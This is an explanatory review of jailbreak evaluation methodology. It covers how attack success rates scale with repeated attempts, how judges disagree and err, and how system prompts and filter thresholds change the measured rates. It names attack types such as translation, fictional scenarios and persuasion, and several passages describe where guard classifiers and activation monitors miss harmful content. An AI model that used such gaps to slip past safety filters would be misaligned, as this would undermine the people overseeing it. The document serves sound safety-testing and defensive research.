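The average probability is α / (α + β). If α is below 1, many requests crowd near zero. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. For large K, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), which gives the prediction:

share left after K attempts = share left after n attempts × (n / K)^α

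Take α = 0.37, which Feng and colleagues fitted for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. If 25% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, the multiplier for 1,000 attempts is (100/1,000)^0.37, or about 0.43. About 11% should then be left, for a predicted any-of-1,000 rate of 89%. A larger α makes the remaining share shrink faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

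A more obvious method is to estimate p for each request from its 100 attempts and apply the any-of-K formula request by request. This handles unequal difficulty but fails on hard requests. A request that fails all 100 times gets an estimate of zero, so the method predicts it will never succeed. But a request with a true p of 0.005 has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

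To test the predictions, Feng and colleagues attacked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with three attack methods and scored the responses with two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to establish the actual rates. They then used a random sample of 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at which at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Across the twelve combinations of model, attack method and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request method. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66.

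The largest error was 6 points, where the method predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Most of the errors were underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety test. This is still good accuracy for a tenth of the attempts. Smaller tests were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about 3 points for 80 requests and ten attempts at each. In a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts, the most stable estimate of α came from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. When the total number of attempts is fixed, testers should therefore usually add more requests before making more attempts at each one.

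Feng and colleagues checked one of the method's assumptions, that a Beta curve fits the data. The curve passed their test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. They describe the three that did not pass as either borderline results or cases where an unusually large number of requests had success rates close to 0 or 1. The 6-point error was in the marginal combination.

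They also assume that attempts at a request are independent and that its p stays fixed. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does a provider that suspends an account after a run of suspicious prompts. A Beta distribution gives no request a probability of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Some requests may be impossible, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds and the rate levels off below 100%. But after 100 failures in a row, a tester can't tell whether a request never succeeds or succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so the estimate of where the rate levels off would depend largely on the assumed curve.

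The data cover one collection of requests and two models without system prompts, and the main test extrapolates only from 100 attempts to 1,000. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the probabilities follow a log-normal curve instead. The exponent would then drift as attempts increase, making a fixed α less reliable the further a tester extrapolates.

The number of attempts can also change which attack appears more effective. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals had a lower one-attempt success rate than a model trained to write suffixes for harmful requests (about 15% versus 27%, according to the fitted curves). By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 attempts they had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A developer who ranked these attacks by single attempts would prioritize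 the one that is less effective over many attempts.

Feng and colleagues therefore suggest reporting how many attempts an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate. For a target of 95%, they predicted 466 attempts where the actual number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223. These predictions used data from 200 attempts per request, so they required little extrapolation. The measure is still useful because a reader can convert the number of attempts into a cost.

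### Repeating the judge or repeating the model

Monteuuis and colleagues applied the all-of-k rule to jailbreaks that had already succeeded once. They used the same four attack methods and five open models as in their temperature tests, with two sizes of the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one can only remove successes, so the finding is the size of the drop in ASR, which was 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations tested. One method's ASR fell from 96% to 80%, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

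The drop of 12 to 24 points in ASR measures the judge's inconsistency, so it doesn't show that many jailbreaks work once and then fail. A harmful verdict can change because the model writes a different response or because the judge gives a different verdict on the same response. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as requiring one, in every combination. If the target model had been writing new responses at a temperature above zero, some would almost certainly have been harmless, and the ASR would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The researchers evidently repeated only the judge's call, although parts of their paper describe regenerating the response.

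Testers can learn whether a prompt works dependably only by collecting several responses, and judging one response several times can give a very different result. Suppose a model fully answers a request half the time and refuses the other half, and the judge never errs. A tester who collects one response and has it judged ten times will record ten harmful verdicts 50% of the time. A tester who collects ten responses and has each judged once will do so about 0.1% of the time.

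The paper is inconsistent about how the judge's temperature affects ASR. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1.0 "inflates" the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In the results section, ASR instead falls by 15 to 54 points, and the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, occurs when ten verdicts are required. The results section is almost certainly right. At temperature 0, a judge always gives its more likely verdict, so a response with an 80% chance of a harmful verdict at a higher temperature would pass every time. At that higher temperature, it would pass ten calls in a row only 11% of the time (0.8^10). If only one verdict is required, raising the temperature could increase or decrease ASR. The same response would pass 80% of the time instead of always, but one with a 20% chance of a harmful verdict would pass sometimes instead of never.

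Published results should include the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts, as Monteuuis and colleagues recommend. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between calls but also hides the judge's uncertainty, because a response it rates 51% likely to be harmful then counts the same as a blatantly harmful one.

They also required the attack to get ten harmful verdicts, instead of one, before it accepted a prompt. This increased the final ASR, measured with ten verdicts, by 12 to 30 points. A search that accepts a prompt after one harmful verdict picks up many borderline cases, which then fail the ten-verdict check.

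The paper is also inconsistent, as noted earlier, about whether the experiment used ten requests or 1,000. The reported figures fit ten. Ten requests with five seeds each make 50 runs, so each run counts for 2 percentage points, and nearly every reported percentage is even. With 50 runs, the 95% interval around an ASR of 86% is about 74% to 93%. With the 5,000 runs that the appendix assumes, it would be about 85% to 87%, so if the error bars in the charts follow the appendix, they are roughly ten times too narrow.

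## How much of the result comes from the judge?

The same model responses can produce an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% or close to zero, depending on who or what judges them. Judges differ in what they count as a success, and each kind of judge makes different mistakes.

### What each kind of judge counts as a success

The simplest judge searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it wrongly counts gibberish as a success, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases, and it misses responses that apologise and then answer in full.

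What a trained classifier counts as success depends on the labelled examples it learned from. The classifier published with HarmBench takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Testers also use guard classifiers such as Llama Guard as judges, although these detect unsafe content in general. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

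A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if the tester gives it a written scoring guide. StrongREJECT, a widely used guide, asks whether the response refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if not), and how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is on scales from 1 to 5. These combine into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5. Another guide, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each.

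Human raters are usually the reference for all other judges, but they also need a definition of harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) labeled responses by whether the model complied. They counted partial compliance as harmful, as well as malicious code that would never run. A team that cared only about usable help would label many of the same responses as failed bypasses.

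### Eight attack methods under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges in the test described at the start, in which they applied eight attack methods to 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. One judge was a list of refusal phrases. Another was a classifier from the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, trained on pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last was the language model Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT guide. The table gives averages over the three target models:

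| Attack method | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
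| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful dialogue | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No disguise | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks as the most successful attack under phrase matching and the classifier, but as the least successful under the model judge. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that went to the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations.

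The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted far more translation attempts as successes than the model judge did, but it counted none of the 150 fictional-scenario attempts as successes, while the model judge counted 56.

The model judge, Qwen3-30B, oddly gave the highest possible score to all 50 persuasively worded requests on Vicuna. This might be partly because Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts, or because the judge is instructed in the StrongREJECT guide to pick the higher rating when in doubt.

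The three columns also differ in how they treat multiple responses to one request. Phrase matching counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier assessed one response picked by a separate scoring model, and the model judge used the highest score it gave any response.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed how many responses two of the attacks could collect on Vicuna, with the model judge scoring both. Originally, rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and fictional scenarios scored 32% with one. When each method was limited to five, fictional scenarios rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

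In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 each undisguised request 100 times. When the model had answered each request only once, all three judges had put the success rate at zero. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One team member read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%.

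The study has no tests of statistical significance, and the team ran the full experiment only once. A gap of 144 successes against 4 in 150 cases is too large for chance, but many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The study also has no independent reference labels, so it can't show how accurate any judge is. Its best evidence against a particular judge is the set of 31 translations, which came from one attack on one model.

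The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet with a model judge.

### From judge errors to a wrong rate

Suppose that a share a of the responses are real successes under the tester's definition. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the remaining responses that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the judge will report:

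expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of the responses from each system are real successes, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. Given that accuracy, the error rates have to be these:

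0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Two judges with these error rates, each 80% accurate, would produce ASRs for a single system that differ by the same 14 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it counts both kinds of error the same way, while in the ASR a missed success and a false one cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

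A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for a. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives ASR − FPR = a × (TPR − FPR), and therefore:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the correction returns 0.5 for both systems. It fails when TPR equals FPR, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information, and it is unreliable when the two are close. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, a rise in measured ASR from 55% to 58% moves the corrected rate from 50% to 80%. If the measured ASR is below the FPR, the corrected rate is negative, which can easily happen when a guardrail blocks nearly everything. The error rates must come from responses like those in the test, because a judge can be much less accurate on another model or attack.

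The formula also applies only to single responses. In an any-of-K rate, false positives build up with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% false positive rate becomes 39.5% over 50 responses if the judge's errors are independent. Even the judge with the lowest false positive rate in Mu's comparison counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset, which would become 95% over 50 responses under the same assumption. Real errors are not independent, and clear refusals probably cause fewer of them, so the actual inflation should be smaller. But an attack that keeps the highest-scoring of many responses still tends to select the judge's mistakes along with the real successes. To correct an any-of-K rate, a tester needs error rates for whole requests, measured with the same K.

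### Style effects

The style of a response also affects how judges label it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not made harmful content harmless.

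The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. The share rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 instead made more errors on harmless responses, wrongly flagging 18% when they read like stories, up from 12%. Rewriting responses as bullet points made almost no difference. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for 2 percentage points and small changes mean little. The HarmBench classifier's rise, however, amounts to 12 responses.

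That classifier flagged 55 of the 100 originals and 39 of the stories, although 50 were harmful in each set. An attack that makes the model write fiction would therefore look weaker than one that gets the same content in plain prose. This may help explain why fictional scenarios scored zero in the table above, although Nguyen and colleagues used a different classifier.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found large effects in general-purpose models too. They asked 11 models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the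 responses had an effect of up to 29 points.

Most bypass tests ask for a verdict on a single response, so the order effect doesn't apply to them, and the effect of an apology may differ in size. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to style. If most safe responses in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge can score well by recognising apologies.

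### The audit of judges on attacked models

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of labelled responses. Schwinn and colleagues argue that such sets don't resemble the responses a judge evaluates in a bypass test, where attacks can distort the text, each target model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are hard to recognise.

They ran five attacks, one of which simply repeated the undisguised request, on 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A StrongREJECT classifier screened the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The paper reports 6,642 labels in its abstract, which matches the sum of the two labelling rounds, but 6,442 in another passage. The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of which people had labelled harmful.

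On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those from Gemma 3 27B. A different score threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 50%.

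Mu found the HarmBench classifier 88.3% accurate on 400 human-labelled responses from another collection, a very different result from that of Schwinn and colleagues. The difference is surely due partly to Schwinn and colleagues removing every response that their first judge labelled safe, including nearly all the plain refusals, which left the cases a judge was most likely to misclassify.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 look like answers, but only 50 of those 100 are harmful. A judge that flags all 100 is 95% accurate over the whole test, but only 50% accurate on the responses that look like answers, and the resulting ASR is 10% when the true rate is 5%. A judge can therefore pass an ordinary validation on all responses and still fail an audit of only those that look like answers.

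So "coin flip" is too strong a description of judges in general, but the audit is right to concentrate on responses that look like answers, because they determine the ASR. The paper reports that 1,437 of these responses were harmful (78%) and 5,205 were harmless (22%), but the percentages are swapped relative to the counts. If the counts are correct, nearly four in five of the responses the first judge flagged were harmless. The paper also says that the number of labels fell as the harm rating rose, which supports this reading.

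Mu also used a dataset without refusals, and the better judges still did well on it. JADES was 95.2% accurate and StrongREJECT 93.0%. But only 73 of the dataset's 330 responses were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 78% accurate. The judge prompt from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, yet more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were failures. This dataset is a narrower test than the audit because all its responses came from one model, GPT-4o mini.

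### Correcting for the judge

Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. On the smallest Gemma model, an attack that tries thousands of random variants of a prompt had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false successes but doesn't restore successes the judge missed. In the terms used above, ASR × precision equals TPR × a, which is close to the true rate a only if the judge misses almost nothing.

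Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 responses with human labels. The published error rates imply that about 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful. They also imply the following results:

| Judge | Harmful responses recognised | ASR it would report | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% | 44% |
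| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier. It isn't useful for the two Qwen models, which have high precision but miss most of the harmful responses. Gao concludes that testers should prefer a trained classifier, but that advice may not hold for larger models with better instructions. Gao didn't tune the judge prompts, and the responses came from the set built to validate this classifier. In Mu's comparison, a 27-billion-parameter model following StrongREJECT or JADES beat the same classifier.

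Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting it as a success. If half of all flagged responses are harmful and errors are independent, five flagged responses will include at least one harmful response 97% of the time. If only a fifth are harmful, this falls to 67%. The calculation assumes that the share of flagged responses that are harmful is the same for every request. If the model never answers a request, every flagged response is a false positive, and a tester who samples long enough will still collect five. Having a person read the five responses solves this problem.

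A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, as the MLCommons benchmark does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had most success with a jury of three models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was much less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies and the order of responses still influenced it. Juries help when their members make different mistakes, but in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the judges often made the same ones. When three of the four judges got a response wrong, the fourth usually did too, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Repeating one judge's verdict, as in the previous section, only tests that judge's consistency.

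Schwinn and colleagues also offer a reduced set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because they chose the requests using the same data they used to measure accuracy. Dropping requests that are hard to judge also changes what the ASR estimates, since subtle harms may be left out of the test.

The most informative check on a judge is to compare its labels with human labels from the same test, and some recent papers do this. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3's labels matched those of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and that all five of its errors overstated the attack's success. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers.

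Automated judges can also understate the danger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a panel of three judges, which agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. Most of the panel's errors were missed jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts.

How the tester picks responses for labelling also matters. For two of its target models, *AI Security Leaderboard* drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. In a test where the judge flags only a few responses, such a sample contains too many flagged ones. Unless the tester reweights it, the sample makes the TPR look better and the FPR look worse than they are in the full test. But the share of harmful responses within each group is still a fair estimate, and the tester can calculate the true rate from those shares:

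a = ASR × (harmful share of flagged) + (1 − ASR) × (harmful share of unflagged)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of responses, and human raters find that 80% of a sample of flagged responses are harmful, as are 2% of a sample of unflagged ones. The true rate is then about 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. Correcting for precision alone would give 8%. Unlike the correction based on TPR and FPR, this one works even with a poor judge, because the harm rates come from human labels and the judge only sorts responses into two groups. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method, which multiplies the number of labels needed.

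Finding the harmful responses a judge missed takes the most labelling when the guardrail is good, because few responses are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues left out unflagged responses because nearly all of them would have been harmless, so labelling them would have used up the budget and turned up few errors. But if a judge flags 1% of responses and raters find nothing harmful among 100 unflagged ones, up to about 3% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, at the 95% confidence level. The true rate could then be about 4%, four times the reported rate.

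## How do system prompts and filter settings change the result?

Whoever deploys a model writes its system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing these instructions changes how readily the model refuses requests, and changing a filter's settings changes what the filter blocks. A bypass rate measured on one deployment of a model can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

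The company that runs a consumer chat app typically writes a long system prompt that users don't see. A developer who calls the same model through the provider's API may send none. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on the model writes its own system prompt, mostly about accounts and cards.

In research, the system prompt comes from the harness, the program that sends requests and collects responses. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) reuses the system prompts of an earlier paper. Vicuna 7B gets two sentences about a helpful assistant, and Llama 2 7B Chat gets a long text that forbids harmful content. *Centered Ablation* (2026) uses no system prompt.

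### The chat template

A model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so software has to join the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The chat template is the rule for joining them, and it puts special markers around each part to show who wrote it. Developers train the model on text in this format, including when they train it to refuse.

The same model can have a different refusal rate when a harness uses a different chat template. A change in template is easy to miss because the model usually still answers in normal sentences. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the tester supplies none, so a paper may mistakenly report "no system prompt". Beyer and colleagues ran different versions of one attack, and the template was one of the details that varied.

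*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes a harness that puts the system prompt and the request inside the same pair of instruction markers, separated only by the label "User:". The operator's rules thus reach the model as part of the user's turn. Results from this setup may not apply to a model trained to prioritize system instructions.

### How far a system prompt moves the rate

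*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that, on one fixed prompt set, the ASR for Llama 2 7B Chat was 7% with a long system message and 100% without one, although the set apparently contained only prompts that had already worked without a system message. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reported a smaller difference for the same model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ASR was 92% without a system prompt, 82% with one that stressed helpfulness, and 51% with the original safety prompt. Llama 2's developer later withdrew that safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

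The widest recent test comes from Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They ran Gemma 3 4B under 100 system prompts that imitated real deployments, with instructions about safety, tone, persona, output format or subject area. They tested each version with 2,622 prompts, including one category of harmless controls. The ASR ranged from 22% to 80% across the system prompts. Without a system prompt, the model had been close to the median of 79 models, so the system prompt alone could make a typical model look unusually safe or unusually weak.

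Part of that range may come from how responses were judged. Helm and colleagues relied mainly on a list of 30 refusal phrases. A system prompt that imposes a persona or a format can change how the model words a refusal, and a refusal that contains none of those phrases would count as a successful bypass.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether a system prompt makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more inclined to refuse. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. They then calculated two measures from signal detection theory:

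d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

Across 13 models, the response criterion c averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher under the answering prompts for every model. Sensitivity (d′) changed less, and the changes differed from model to model. More explicit instructions also lowered c but did not reliably raise d′.

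A model with the average d′ of about 2.37 refuses 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones at a c of 0.30, and 74% and 4% at a c of 0.55. A tester who sent only harmful requests would see non-refusals rise from 19% to 26% and might conclude that the model had become worse at recognising harm, although d′ was the same.

Non-refusals include clarifying questions and safe alternatives, so not all of them are bypasses. The labels are also uncertain. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the response, and its final labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 responses.

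Measurements on current large models are scarce. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but sent each only 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, and none of the requests used a disguise. This is far too little data to show how much a system prompt changes the bypass rate of any of the three.

### What an operator can set in a filter

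Many guard classifiers give each text a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through one such filter at four thresholds:

| Filter blocks scores of at least | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 3 |
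| 0.9 | 45 | 1 |

The same classifier can miss anywhere from 4% to 45% of harmful requests, depending on its settings. Suppose a rival product lets through 15 of 100 harmful requests and blocks 3 harmless ones. When the first filter is set to block 3 harmless requests too, it lets through 22 harmful ones, so the rival performs better in that comparison even though its 15% miss rate is higher than the first filter's minimum of 4%. A bypass rate is therefore weak evidence of a filter's quality unless it is reported with the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests refused.

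Operators have good reason not to choose the lowest threshold. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter set to 0.5 in this example would stop 90 of them, along with about 8,000 harmless requests.

The operator may also be able to choose which categories of harm the filter looks for. If a test covers eleven equally large categories and the operator has switched two of them off, 18% of the requests go straight to the target model. Even with every category on, a filter can miss harms its makers never defined. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested several models as supervisors of conversations with companion chatbots. Llama Guard 4 flagged nothing, probably because its standard categories don't cover the emotional harms being tested.

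Some guard classifiers and general-purpose models take a written policy instead, and its wording affects the results. In the companion study, 12.9% of the content was concerning before any supervision. The most detailed instructions cut this to 5.2%, but the supervisor intervened wrongly in 4.6% of cases. A shorter version cut it only to 9.0%, with wrong interventions in 2.4% of cases. This looks like the same trade-off as moving a threshold.

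*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models that decide whether a coding agent may take an action, and reports that stating policy boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. It compares models by recall minus false-positive rate, which doesn't rise if a model simply blocks more actions indiscriminately. The researchers had to rerun part of the comparison on all 23 models after they noticed that the position of the introductory text in the prompt had varied.

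A filter can read the input, the output or both, and some filters receive only one type of content, such as text. A second filter catches some of what the first one misses, but its false alarms add to the total. If each blocks 3% of harmless requests, the two together block up to 6%.

### Comparing filters at the same false-refusal rate

Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared their arrangements at the same refusal rate on harmless prompts. With the thresholds they first reported, the arrangement that sent doubtful prompts on and checked the answers refused 4.0% of harmless prompts. It answered 18.5% of the harmful prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. The plain input filter, retuned to refuse the same 4.0% of harmless prompts, answered 14.5% of the harmful ones. When they also retuned the thresholds of the output-checking arrangement, it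 answered 12.5%, fewer than the input filter.

These figures correspond to 37, 29 and 25 prompts out of 200, so the differences are small. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. When they capped false refusals at 10% on one set of prompts and tested on another, the false-refusal rate on the second set was 14%. A false-refusal rate from tuning therefore can't replace one measured on new prompts.

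The choice of harmless prompts also affects the result. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activations. One version of the test based the threshold on plainly worded harmless prompts, about 1% of which the monitors flagged. At that threshold, one monitor caught 72% to 79% of the reworded harmful prompts that the model had answered.

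Rewording can also make a harmless prompt look suspicious. At equal false-alarm rates on reworded prompts, the monitors did no better than the model's own refusals. At its published threshold, one existing monitor flagged about the same share of harmless and harmful reworded prompts, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart.

Lowering a filter's threshold does not fix every weakness either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes 647 harmful requests, each written in three ways with the same intent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the softest, which the target model answered most often. The researchers then lowered the thresholds of four guard classifiers until they flagged 10% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1%. All four still caught a larger share of the requests the model would have refused than of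 those it would have answered.

The balance of errors can also differ between tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard classifiers, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked far more than they missed. In the test by Eiras and colleagues described earlier, however, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses.

False refusals matter just as much for defences in the prompt. Helm and colleagues put an example of a refused request before each user prompt, choosing the example that lowered the ASR most. Under phrase matching, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks not used to choose the example, harmful answers fell about as much as harmless ones. Most of the effect was a general increase in refusals, although the ASR alone would suggest a successful defence.

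### Searching for the best configuration

Operators usually tune system prompts and filters by hand. Abdulkadir treated the task as a search through a fixed list of configurations. He wrote four safety instructions for Mistral 7B, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, each of which could be on or off. A filter could be off, "mild" or "strict". The 16 combinations of instructions and three filter modes gave 48 configurations.

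The mild mode blocked exchanges that the classifier scored at 0.5 or more, and the strict mode blocked those at 0.8 or more, so "strict" blocked less. A test report should give the threshold as well as the name of the setting.

Each configuration received 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. The search tried to minimise this score, after rescaling each term:

score = 0.4 × malware ASR + 0.4 × jailbreak ASR + 0.1 × harmless prompts flagged + 0.1 × response time

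With no safety instructions and no filter, the malware ASR was 48% and the jailbreak ASR 98%. Adding the strict filter lowered them to 38% and 90%. The instructions alone did little to lower the ASR. The malware ASR was 50% with all four instructions and 60% with one set of three.

Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that picks each configuration based on earlier results. It ran 24 trials with 10 prompts from each set, and he retested the best five configurations on all 50. The search took roughly an eighth as long as the full grid and found configurations about as good as the grid's best. But 24 trials could cover half of the possible configurations, so much of the time saved came from sending fewer prompts per trial.

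With 50 prompts, the 95% interval for a rate near 48% extends about 14 percentage points either way. Without safety instructions, the malware ASR was 44% in mild mode and 38% in strict mode, even though the mild filter blocks everything the strict one would. Chance differences between the sampled responses probably explain the higher rate in mild mode. The lowest of 48 such rates also tends to be low partly by chance.

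A bigger problem is that the same classifier filtered the responses and judged them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the judge share any blind spots, but using one classifier for both may also have produced false successes. In mild mode, every exchange that scores at least 0.5 gets a standard refusal. If the judge uses the same threshold for harm, no unblocked response can count as a success. The remaining successes must then be standard refusals, which the classifier flags because it reads them together with the jailbreak prompt. This would explain why the jailbreak ASR was 88% or 90% in nearly every mild configuration, whatever the instructions.

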